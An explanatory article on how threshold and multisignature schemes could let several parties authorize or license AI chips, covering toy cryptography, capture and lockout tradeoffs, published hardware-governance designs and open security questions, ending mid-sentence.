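# How threshold signature schemes for AI hardware control could be captured or broken

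## How a group of signers could authorize AI chips

Training and running the most capable AI systems takes large numbers of specialized processors, usually called AI chips. A handful of companies make nearly all of them, and some AI governance researchers want to build controls into the hardware itself. Under one family of proposals, a chip would run, or accept new rules about what it may run, only after receiving a digitally signed message from an outside authority. In the simplest version, offline licensing, the message is a licence that lets a chip do a fixed amount of work and then expires (this is unrelated to export licences). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the result as a "controllable pause button" for AI development.

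A single authority with one key would be an obvious target for thieves, and other governments might not want to depend on it. These concerns motivate k-of-n authorization, in which at least k of n named parties must approve. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) suggests that several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, might have to sign each licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists licensing by several parties as an open research question. No public account describes such a system in use on AI chips, so evidence on how one might fail has to come from the underlying mathematics and from other systems that use the same rule.

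### Keys, signatures and licences

To make digital signatures, a signer generates a pair of numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key and signs with it, and shares the public key, which others can use only to check signatures.

A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature methods, shows how a signer uses a private key to make a signature that anyone can check with the public key. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "2", the signer raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 29 to the 3rd power, dividing by 33, and confirming that the remainder is 2, the original message. A forger without the 7 would have to search for a number that passes this check. With 33 the search takes a minute, which is why real keys are hundreds of digits long.

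According to *Digital Signatures*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a digital signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has changed it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence. But the mathematical check establishes only that somebody used the private key on exactly this message. The check gives the same result if a thief used the key, or if somebody deceived or threatened its rightful owner into signing.

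In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file that holds an allowance of clock cycles, the identity number of one chip and a serial number. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or roughly six days of work at two billion cycles a second. The chip checks that the identity number matches its own, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature is valid under a stored public key. It runs only if all three checks pass, and it stops when the allowance is used up.

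None of this needs a network connection, because all the information the chip needs is either in the file or already in its memory. The owner of an isolated data centre could e-mail the regulator a list of chip numbers and carry the licences in by hand.

Nothing stored on the chip, including the public key, helps an owner forge a licence. But an owner who could replace the public key with their own could sign as many licences as they liked, so O'Gara and colleagues would keep the original key in memory that nobody can modify. Petrie puts it in the firmware, the chip's built-in software, which the chip accepts only with the manufacturer's signature. Whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key could therefore make altered firmware look genuine, however many regulators share the power to license.

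### Splitting a key into shares

Keeping a private key in one place risks losing it in a single accident, but keeping copies in several places gives thieves more chances to steal it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle about the same difficulty. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir instead uses school geometry to give each person a single number.

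Take the toy private key, 7, and three signers, any two of whom should be able to recover it. Hide the 7 in a straight line:

f(x) = 7 + 3x

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The slope, 3, is a random choice. Each signer gets the height at one other point, and that number is their key share:

- first signer: f(1) = 10
- second signer: f(2) = 13
- third signer: f(3) = 16

Two points determine a line, so any two signers can calculate its starting value. The first and second signers hold 10 and 13, a rise of 3 in one step, so they subtract 3 from 10 to get 7. The first and third find a rise of 6 in two steps, which is also 3 per step, and get the same result. The second and third subtract two steps of 3 from 13, which also gives 7.

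A single signer has only one point, and a line runs through that point from every possible starting height. For the holder of the 10, the secret could be 4 with a slope of 6, or 9 with a slope of 1.

With ordinary whole numbers, a share leaks a little information. The second signer knows that 13 is the secret plus twice some whole number, so the secret must be odd. Shamir's scheme avoids this by wrapping its arithmetic round at a prime number, as hours wrap round at twelve. If the prime is 17, the three shares are still 10, 13 and 16, but the slope may be anything from 0 to 16 and the secret could now be even. For example, a secret of 4 with a slope of 13 gives 30 at the second point, which wraps round to 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Since all the slopes were equally likely, all the secrets are too, and no amount of computing power will help the second signer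 choose between them.

For a higher threshold k, the curve is a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes at least k points to determine. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, give a 3-of-5 example with the secret 6 and the curve 6 + 9x + 8x², with values wrapping round to 0 at 11. The five shares are 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9. Any three of them, together with their positions on the curve, are enough to recover the 6.

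Shamir also pointed out that a group can renew its shares without changing the secret, by choosing a new slope for the line. If the line becomes 7 + 5x, the shares (still wrapping at 17) are 12, 0 and 5. A thief who stole the first signer's old share, 10, last year and steals the second signer's new share, 0, today will combine them into 3 instead of the secret, 7. If the group renews its shares regularly, a thief therefore has to collect k shares between one renewal and the next.

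### One joint signature or several separate ones

Secret sharing by itself protects a key only in storage. If signers had to combine their shares each time they signed, the whole key would briefly be on one machine, where it could be copied. With a threshold signature, at least k holders of key shares together produce one ordinary-looking signature without ever assembling the key.

NIST's 2019 report *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* describes a simple version of RSA in which the signers' shares add up to the private key. In the toy example, the key 7 can be split into shares of 1, 2 and 4. Each signer raises the message, 2, to the power of their share, which gives 2, 4 and 16. The product of these results is 128, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33. This is the same signature that the undivided key produced, and no signer had to reveal their share. This version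 needs all three signers. A 2-of-3 version needs a more elaborate way of combining the pieces, but cryptographers have known how to do this for decades.

Someone had to know the 7 to split it. This person is called the dealer, and a dishonest dealer can bypass the threshold by using the full key to sign alone. Brandão and colleagues note that the parties can instead generate the key jointly, so that it is never in one place, even during setup.

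The other way to apply a k-of-n rule is a multisignature. Each party keeps its own complete key pair, and an action needs k separate signatures. The chip must store a list of n public keys and the number k. It checks each signature against the list and counts the valid ones.

A chip that checks a multisignature stores the whole list of signers and can identify which of them approved. If the group uses a threshold signature instead, the chip stores one public key and runs the same check as for a single signer. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a threshold scheme whose output does not reveal that a group signed. A chip with such a key could not distinguish a licence signed by regulators A and B from one signed by B and C.

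Some cryptographers use "threshold signature" more broadly. In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022), Boneh and Komlo distinguish private threshold signatures, which reveal nothing about who took part, from accountable ones, which identify every participant. The accountable kind is close to a multisignature. According to *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, it is common in finance because signers there have to answer for what they sign. From here on, "threshold signature" means the private kind.

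Both multisignatures and threshold signatures have drawbacks for chip control. After a wrongful licence, investigators can see from a multisignature whose keys to examine, while with a threshold signature they have to rely on whatever logs the signers kept. But when a signer loses a key or leaves the group, a multisignature scheme needs a new key list on every chip, and there may be millions of chips, some of them offline. A threshold group can issue new key shares without updating the chips. Threshold signing is also less settled. In January 2026 NIST was still asking for submissions to build up a body of reference material (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*).

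### Capture and lockout

A k-of-n rule can fail in two opposite ways. In a capture, someone obtains k valid approvals for something that the signers as a group did not mean to authorize. The chip accepts these approvals whether they were obtained by theft, deception, bribery or force. In a lockout, so many signers are lost, absent or unwilling that the rest cannot provide k approvals.

Capture takes k of the n signers. Lockout occurs once n − k + 1 signers are out of action, because the k − 1 who remain are one too few to sign.

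| Rule | Signers needed for capture (k) | Signers needed for lockout (n − k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |

In a k-of-n scheme, the number of signers needed to capture it (k) and the number whose loss or refusal locks it (n − k + 1) always add up to n + 1. With a fixed group, each increase of one in k makes capture harder by one signer and lockout easier by one. Going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 means that a thief needs all three keys, but also that one failed hard drive or one government changing its mind can block every authorization. Shamir noted in 1979 that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group of mutually suspicious parties. For robust key storage, he suggested n = 2k − 1, which makes the two numbers equal, as in 2-of-3 and 5-of-9.

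The harm from a lockout depends on what the group signs. Chips that need fresh licences stop working when their old ones expire, but if the group signs only changes to the rules, the chips keep running under the old rules, including any that turn out to be mistaken.

Adding signers is the only way to raise both numbers, but it helps less than the table suggests. NIST warns against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security, since each additional share is another thing to attack. The lockout figure is also a best case, because a signer who submits a bad piece instead of none can spoil a joint signature. The group then needs a way to identify the bad piece before it can try again without that signer.

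Both counts also treat signers as independent. If all nine signers run the same software, one flaw in it can compromise them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Five signers with the same owner, or in the same country, may all comply with one court order. Such signer concentration can reduce a 5-of-9 rule to something close to 1-of-1. Any estimate of the likelihood of capture depends more on these links than on k and n.

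### Bridges, validators and shared wallets

Most practical experience with k-of-n rules comes from cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrencies record payments and ownership on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common. Anyone who can produce the right signature can move the assets recorded on it.

In a shared wallet, a k-of-n rule governs the keys to a set of assets. The Ethereum blockchain project's guide to shared custody, last reviewed in April 2026, gives the example of a bank that issues a bond under a 2-of-3 policy across its compliance, operations and treasury departments. Operations requests a transfer, a program checks the destination and amount against the bank's limits, compliance approves, and two signing machines produce a joint signature. The guide warns that enough colluding machines can compromise the key, and that the machines can't produce a signature if too few of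 them are reachable. It also warns that a checking program that has been tampered with can release signatures that break the bank's rules, even if no key has been stolen.

A bridge moves assets between two blockchains. Typically it holds a customer's coins on the first blockchain and issues matching claims on the second. Neither blockchain can read the other, so most bridges rely on a group of signers to vouch that a deposit or withdrawal took place. If k of them vouch for one that didn't, the bridge pays out money it owes to other people.

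A validator is a machine that votes on or signs a blockchain's own records. Many blockchains treat a record as final once validators with more than two thirds of the votes have signed it. Voting power usually depends on how much money each validator's operator has put at stake, so a few large operators can have more of it than hundreds of small ones.

These blockchain systems provide evidence because they follow the rule proposed for AI chips and their failures are public. Anyone can look up the time and amount of a theft on the ledger, and all users can see when a blockchain has stopped because too few signers have signed. Banks and armed forces also split keys, but they seldom publish what went wrong.

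Licensing AI chips differs from securing a cryptocurrency bridge in several ways. A forged licence is useful only to someone who has the chips, whereas stolen coins are worth money to anyone, so there should be fewer potential thieves, though they may include more governments. A group of national regulators should also be harder to compromise in a single attack than bridge signers, many of which have been servers controlled by one company. But detection would probably be slower, because a chip running on a wrongly signed licence behaves like every other licensed chip, while a robbed bridge has customers who notice that their money is gone.

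## What the published designs for AI chips specify

Depending on the published design, the k-of-n group signs to approve one training run, another week of operation by every covered chip in the world, a new set of rules, or half a day's work by one tiny circuit. What the group approves largely determines how often the signers must act, whether a person can look at what they are signing, and how much stops when a signature is missing. Few of the designs are complete, and most fill only a few paragraphs or an appendix in a longer paper on AI policy.

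### Approving a training run

To train a large AI model, a developer runs thousands of chips together, often for weeks or months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), describes a scheme in which the chips would start such a job only after every party in a group had signed it. The signers could be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry, Heim and colleagues call the idea speculative and think perhaps only extreme scenarios could justify it.

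Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that several authorized people must act together to open. They argue that involving several people reduces the risk of error and malice, and makes decisions about the weapon more accountable. The comparison is weaker for the people than for the lock, because officers who can unlock a nuclear weapon serve one government, which chose them and can replace them. A regulator, an auditing firm and an international body have no common superior who could settle a dispute between them or replace a signer who stops responding.

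Sastry and colleagues are wary of the veto power their scheme creates. It spreads power out by preventing any developer from starting a dangerous run alone, but it also lets every signer block any run, including a beneficial one, which gives each signer a great deal of power. They point out that in other fields, well-meant efforts to give many stakeholders a veto have held up desirable progress, sometimes towards the goals the vetoes were supposed to serve.

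Signers also need enough information about a training run to judge its risk, but the run may involve trade secrets, so its developer will want to disclose as little as possible. Sastry and colleagues suggest more research on zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a developer prove, for example, that a run stays below a size limit without revealing anything else about it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) includes the same mechanism in a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All parties would have to approve a workload before the chips ran it, so diverted chips would be of little use to smugglers.

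### One weekly signature for every chip

Vitalik Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) describes a much blunter scheme. If legal liability proved too weak a safeguard, Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer devices, would contain a protected chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three signatures a week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.

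Under this 3-of-3 rule, any one body could switch off all the chips by doing nothing. That is more or less the purpose of a pause button, but the same complete lockout could happen by accident, for instance if a cyberattack or a dispute over its budget kept one body from signing that week.

The signatures aren't tied to a particular device, so there is no practical way to authorize one machine without authorizing all the others. Buterin likes this because a shutdown that relies on law alone could gradually acquire exemptions, such as one for armed forces. But the signers also can't single out a stolen machine, because the message that keeps a hospital's servers running also works on a smuggler's.

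The design includes an optional safeguard in which the chips also demand a zero-knowledge proof that someone has published the signatures on a blockchain. If the three bodies announced a pause but secretly signed another week of operation for their allies, anyone who checked the blockchain could then find out.

### Signing changes to the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks the chip's work and can block it. The paper calls this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The second processor could enforce rules such as a limit on the size of a training run. Its firmware contains the rules, and the signing group's main job is to sign new versions of it.

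Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out the k-of-n check as a short program. The processor stores a list of authorized signers with their public keys, and the number k. When an update arrives, it goes through these steps:

1. It calculates a fingerprint of the new firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters the firmware at all.
2. It takes the attached signatures one by one and skips any from a signer who is not on the list.
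3. It skips any further signature from a signer it has already counted.
4. It checks each remaining signature against the fingerprint and that signer's public key.
5. It accepts the update as soon as it has counted k valid signers, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

Suppose the rule is 3-of-5 and an update carries two signatures from keyholder A, one from keyholder B and one from an outsider. Only two keyholders have signed, so the processor rejects the update.

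This is a multisignature, so the update itself shows who approved it. Showing that a signer did not approve something is harder, and Petrie and Aarne think it would probably take evidence from every device that holds that signer's private key.

The threshold can depend on the type of update. A whole new firmware version might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within a permitted range. An update can also change the list of signers, or k itself. This lets the group admit a member or retire a stolen key without touching the hardware. It also makes a single capture more damaging, because a wrongful update could remove the honest signers from the list, leaving them unable to sign a corrective update. The designers could permanently rule out some changes, but only with logic that nobody can modify later, which would leave the group less able to respond to new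 risks.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how states might share control of chip rules under a treaty. In the basic version, a small set of approvers, each a major state or bloc, must all sign every rule change. Smaller states could act together as one approver. Unanimity keeps a coalition from writing rules against a rival, for example by throttling a type of chip that mainly one country uses. But the rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept, and each additional approver makes agreement slower.

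The alternative they consider is a vote, with k of n votes needed and perhaps more votes for some states than for others. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a change alone, and give this number as n − k. The correct number is n − k + 1, the same as for a lockout. For example, if six of nine votes are needed, n − k is three. If a state with three votes refuses, the others still have the six they need, but if a state with four votes refuses, they have only five. A government that negotiated for exactly n − k votes would therefore be unable to block a change alone.

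### When the approvers disagree

Each firmware version would expire, for example after three months, and the chip would lock if its owner had installed nothing newer. Without this expiry, owners could avoid new rules by declining to install them. Sending a "stop" message to noncompliant chips wouldn't help, as Petrie and colleagues note, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip.

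Because each version expires and every approver must sign the next one, any single approver can lock everybody's chips by withholding its signature. A state could refuse to sign and demand concessions as the expiry date approaches. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially dangerous if that state has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because the lockout would then hurt only the others.

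The proposed remedy is to let some fraction of the approvers extend the life of the current version. But after all the approvers agree on stricter rules, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old version for its own data centres. The chips there would have no way to detect that newer rules exist.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret extensions harder and hold-ups easier. With three approvers, the numbers work out as follows:

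| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed for a secret extension | Approvers needed to let all chips lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie discuss the case in the middle row, where two approvers could hold the system hostage and make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome this if the two used their leverage to insist on more safety or a fairer distribution of benefits.

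Two technical remedies have been suggested for secret extensions. Chips could report which version they run and block any return to an older one. But an owner could run some chips in a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver could keep its private key inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and cannot produce two conflicting approvals. How this would work needs further research. Buterin's idea of accepting only published signatures might also help, since a secret extension would no longer unlock anything.

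Extensions keep chips running under the existing rules, but they don't stop a state from vetoing repairs. A state that has found a flaw that frees its own chips from those rules can refuse to sign the repair while everyone else stays bound. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to key states. Partly for this reason, they expect an agreement to be more stable if the chips only report how their owners use them and enforce nothing. If one side cheats, the others can then leave at once.

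A chip whose firmware has expired could fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of locking. The baseline would always permit small computations, and perhaps certain workloads that the authorities have permanently approved. This would limit what a hostile or absent approver could do to ordinary users. States might even accept a k-of-n vote without a veto if they could always fall back on the baseline, though Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely. Petrie and Aarne also warn that nobody could force users to replace the baseline, so a security flaw in it would remain on any chip whose owner wanted to keep it.

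A flexHEG device could also require an operating licence, and Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting one from any of several major states. All of those states would then have to refuse a licence to disable someone's chips, which makes a lockout very hard, but a single stolen or misused key would be enough to license a chip that every other state wanted off. The same treaty could combine this 1-of-n rule for running the chip with an n-of-n rule for changing its firmware.

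### A licence for every block

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes licensing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across each AI chip, rather than sending one weekly message to the whole world. Each block does a simple but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works only while it has some allowance left. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, falls by one with each operation, and rises only when the block receives a valid licence.

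To get a licence, a block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner. The authority signs that number, and the block checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old licence or pass one block's licence to another.

Anyone who wanted to run the chip without licences would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits right next to them. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up only about half a percent of Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion.

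All this protects against people who tamper with the chip. A thief with the authority's private key would not need to touch it. Petrie lists key theft among the threats to the system outside the chip, since it would allow "unlimited valid licenses". His countermeasures are:

- a quorum of independent parties, for example with a multisignature
- hardware security modules, which are devices that sign with a key without releasing it
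- strict physical access controls
- different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only some of them

He also considers the opposite case, in which an attacker destroys every copy of the keys and the chips never run again. To guard against this, he proposes encrypted backups in several places, along with the same security modules and access controls. These backups would make theft easier. His detailed design has a single authority, and he leaves approval by several parties to future work.

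Petrie would also mix several types of block on one chip, in case one type has an unknown weakness. Some would check secrets that the authority had shared with the chip in advance, instead of using public keys. Petrie does not discuss what this means for a k-of-n group, but the group's signatures couldn't license these blocks, so it would need a separate arrangement for the database of shared secrets. Since the chip needs nearly all its blocks, losing that database would stop the chip even if every signer were available and willing to sign.

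### How often the signers would have to sign

The designs differ enormously in how much signing they involve. The table assumes a million chips.

| Design | What one approval covers | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin | every chip, for a week | 52 a year, or 156 signatures |
| Aarne and Petrie | one firmware version, for about three months | about 4 a year |
| Petrie's 2024 licensing design | one chip, for about six days | about 2 a second |
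| Petrie's off-switches | one block, for half a day | about 23,000 a second |

Petrie does not calculate a signing rate, so the last figure is inferred from a footnote. To show how unlikely a block is ever to repeat a random number, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day. This comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. The footnote's five-year total of 36 trillion licences is ten times what these inputs give. That total would fit 10,000 blocks per chip, which would raise the rate to about 230,000 a second. Even with weekly licences and 1,000 blocks per chip, the authority would have to issue more than 1,600 a second.

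If there are only a few signing rounds a year, people can sign manually. *Governable AI* (2025) describes such a procedure, in which new rules take effect only if M of N authorized people sign them. Each signer plugs a hardware key into a terminal, and a chip inside the key signs the rules. A government could have its experts study the new rules for weeks beforehand.

At thousands of licences a second, machines have to sign, and people can only decide in advance which requests the machines should grant. Approval under a 5-of-9 rule would then mean that five programs had compared the request with a list of permitted chips, not that five officials had considered it. A common-cause failure, such as an error in a registry from which all five programs copy their list, could produce all five approvals.

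The choice between signature types also matters more at this speed. With a 5-of-9 multisignature, the signers would together produce more than 100,000 signatures a second, and each tiny block would have to check and count five signatures for every licence. With a threshold signature, the block would check only one, as it does now, but the signers' machines would have to cooperate on every licence.

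The group could instead sign rarely and have the chip track how much computing is used. In *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), people affected by an AI system periodically spend a special currency to support or oppose its continued operation. If the supporters prevail, the system gets one signed licence with a computing budget, and the hardware measures how much of that budget the system has used. Chandra and colleagues stress that the real authority is whoever holds the signing key, whether a regulator or a threshold group of stakeholder representatives. Even a fair vote has little effect if the key holder can sign a different result.

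### Which keys a group could replace

In the off-switch design, the manufacturer builds the public keys into the circuit, so no update can change them. Petrie prefers this because nobody can load a wrong key after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. But anyone who steals the matching private key can use it for as long as the chips last. Using separate keys for each batch limits the damage, and even then the only complete remedy is to replace the affected chips.

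How quickly theft weakens such a scheme depends on the type of signature. If the circuit contains a multisignature list, a key stolen in the chip's first year still works in its fifth, so thefts add up. With a threshold signature, regularly renewing the key shares makes previously stolen shares useless. But a thief who collects k shares between two renewals has the private key, and later renewals can't undo that.

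FlexHEG devices are easier to repair after a key theft. The manufacturer loads the approvers' public keys during assembly, and later updates can replace them. If one key in a 5-of-9 group is stolen, the other eight signers can vote to remove it from the list.

If every approver must sign a change to the rules, one lost private key would mean the rules could never be changed again, because the approver who lost it could not sign the update that would replace it. A majority could keep the chips running by extending the old firmware, but nobody could fix a flaw in that firmware. The group could avoid this with a lower threshold for replacing keys, which Petrie and Aarne's version of the check allows. However, a coalition that met the lower threshold could also replace the key of an approver who had not lost it, which would remove that approver's veto.

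Neither Buterin nor Sastry and colleagues specify where the chips would store their public keys, so readers cannot tell how either scheme would recover from a theft.

### Where things stood in December 2026

No public account describes an AI chip that needs k of n signatures to run or to change its rules, even as a prototype. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), already mentioned multisignatures for renewing the rules and expressed the hope of having compelling prototypes of such chips by the end of 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and put multi-party control of training runs in the lowest of four categories, "speculative", with the remark "No prototype exists". Open questions include how to manage the keys, who selects the signers and what to do when one of them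 doesn't respond.

Single-authority licences and off-switches are somewhat more developed. Ansari judges that off-switches still need research and development, but that licensing is partly feasible because it could build on security features that chips already have. The H100, for example, checks for signed firmware when it starts. Intel already sells licences that unlock processor features, under the name Intel On Demand. A single company controls each of these commercial systems, so in effect they follow a 1-of-1 rule.

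Even a finished design would take years to come into wide use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If a project started at the end of 2026, its chips would therefore reach wide use sometime between about 2032 and 2034.

Lawmakers have concentrated on location checks and sales bans for chips, neither of which involves approval by several signers. The US Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips to prevent smuggling to China. Companies could use inspections, their own attestations or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill was one of three chip-security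 measures under consideration for the annual defence bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, but Congress had not yet passed the package. The package's main provision would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

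It is unclear how ready the chipmakers are. The industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review, which interviewed Foster, also asked Nvidia about its Fleet Intelligence software. No published account connects that software with k-of-n approval.

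Location checks could still become a form of authorization. One method measures how long a chip takes to exchange messages with a trusted server at a known place, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. If a later rule made chips lock whenever this check failed, whoever ran the servers could disable a chip by not answering it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could hide their identity from the servers and accept servers from several states, so that no one government could switch them off by refusing to reply.

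## What the cryptography proves, and what audits of signing software found

All of these designs assume that a chip will never accept a signature from fewer than k signers. Cryptographers have proved a precise version of this, called unforgeability, for several threshold schemes. Suppose an attacker controls k − 1 signers, knows their key shares, and can get the honest signers to sign any number of other messages. The attacker still cannot, in any practical amount of time, produce a valid signature on a message that the honest signers did not approve.

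Security definitions for threshold signatures differ on how many honest signers must approve a message before it can be signed. Suppose an attacker controls two signers in a 5-of-9 group and one honest signer approves a message. The message then has three approvals, two short of the threshold. The weakest definition doesn't rule out a signature in this case, because it covers only messages that no honest signer approved. Stronger definitions rule out a signature until three honest signers have approved. Tan, Wang and Chow (2026) point out in *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* that FROST2, an efficient variant of the FROST scheme, had reached only grade 2 on a scale that runs to 4. A government that buys a scheme because it is "proved secure" should ask which definition the proof uses.

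The proofs work by showing that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. They hold only if:

- the problem really is that hard
- the group generated its keys correctly and in secret
- the software and hardware do what the published scheme describes
- the attacker corrupts fewer than k signers and, in some proofs, chooses them before signing begins

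### How FROST makes a signature

FROST, which Connolly and colleagues specify, is a threshold version of the Schnorr signature. It relies on a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. A toy version starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 8, keeping only the remainder after division by 103 each time. The results are 8, 64, 100, 79, 14, 9, 72 and so on. The 17th result is 1, and then the sequence repeats.

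The earlier example used the private key 7 and the shares 10, 13 and 16, with arithmetic that wraps at 17. The public key is the 7th number in the sequence, 72. Working back from 72 to 7 is called the discrete logarithm problem. A forger can solve the toy version by trying all 17 possibilities, but in one common version of FROST the number of possibilities has 76 digits.

The specification does not prescribe a method for generating keys. If the group uses a dealer, the dealer must choose good random numbers, keep them confidential and delete them afterwards. The dealer also sends out values that each signer can use to check their own share, and the signers must stop if they did not all receive the same values.

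Suppose the first and second signers now want to sign a message. They work in two rounds, usually through a coordinator who passes messages between them:

1. In the first round, each signer picks a secret random number and publishes the number at that position in the sequence. The first signer picks 4 and publishes 79. The second picks 5 and publishes 14.
2. The coordinator multiplies the published numbers. The product of 79 and 14 is 1,106, which leaves a remainder of 76.
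3. Everyone calculates a number called the challenge from the 76, the public key and the message. Say it is 5.
4. In the second round, each signer multiplies their share by the challenge and by a weight, and adds their random number. The weights are the ones that recover the key from these two shares, 2 and −1, since 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. The first signer gets 4 + 2 × 10 × 5 = 104, which wraps round to 2. The second gets 5 − 13 × 5 = −60, which wraps round to 8.
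5. The coordinator adds the 2 and the 8. The signature is the pair 76 and 10.

To check the signature, a chip looks up the 10th number in the sequence, which is 93. It then raises the public key, 72, to the power of the challenge, 5, which leaves a remainder of 8. Multiplying 8 by 76 gives 608, which leaves a remainder of 93. The signature is valid because this matches the number the chip looked up. A single signer who held the whole key and picked the random number 9 would have produced the same pair.

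The random numbers keep the shares hidden, so signers must delete each random number after use and never reuse one. In the real protocol, unlike the toy version, each signer picks two random numbers and combines them in a way that depends on the message and on everything the signers have published. This blocks a type of forgery that threatened earlier Schnorr threshold schemes.

The coordinator holds no secrets. Even a dishonest coordinator working with k − 1 signers cannot forge a signature, but it can stop the group from signing. Any participating signer can do the same, because everyone who starts a signing has to finish it correctly. The coordinator can identify a signer who submits a bad piece of the signature by checking the piece against a public key for that signer's share. FROST leaves it to the application to notice signers who fail to answer. Connolly and colleagues mention an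 add-on protocol, ROAST, that makes FROST robust against such disruption.

### Attackers who choose their targets as they go

Early security proofs for FROST covered static corruption, in which the attacker chooses which signers to corrupt before the protocol starts. Under adaptive corruption, the attacker can watch the signers and choose targets during the protocol.

Brandão and Peralta describe a classic design that is safe against an attacker who must choose which signers to corrupt before the protocol starts, but not against one who can choose later. The protocol gives all the power to a small group of signers that is hard to guess in advance, then announces who they are. Suppose it picks 5 of 100 signers at random. An attacker who must choose 20 signers beforehand will have all five about once in 4,900 attempts. An attacker who can wait for the announcement only has to corrupt those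 five.

FROST does not delegate its power like this, but whether it is secure against adaptive corruption was a well-known open problem until two papers at a 2025 conference partly answered it. *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) covers schemes like FROST, in which each share has its own public key and all the shares lie on one curve. It shows that nobody can prove such schemes fully secure against adaptive corruption without changing them or assuming that a certain search problem is hard. A fast solution to that problem would make an attack possible.

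*On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025) proves, under the assumptions used in earlier proofs, that FROST withstands half as many adaptive corruptions as static ones. In a 5-of-9 group, that means two corrupted signers instead of four. The proof extends to all four only if a closely related search problem is hard. In January, *On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites, 2026) still described the hardness of this problem and the one it is related to as an open question. Other schemes face difficulties too. *On the Adaptive Security of Key-Unique Threshold Signatures* (Ciampi, Crites and colleagues, 2025) gives two impossibility results for schemes in which each public key corresponds to only one secret key.

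None of this is a working attack on FROST. But anyone trying to capture a chip-licensing group would probably be adaptive, because the signers would be well-known institutions that keep signing for years.

Cryptographers have since designed schemes without the gap:

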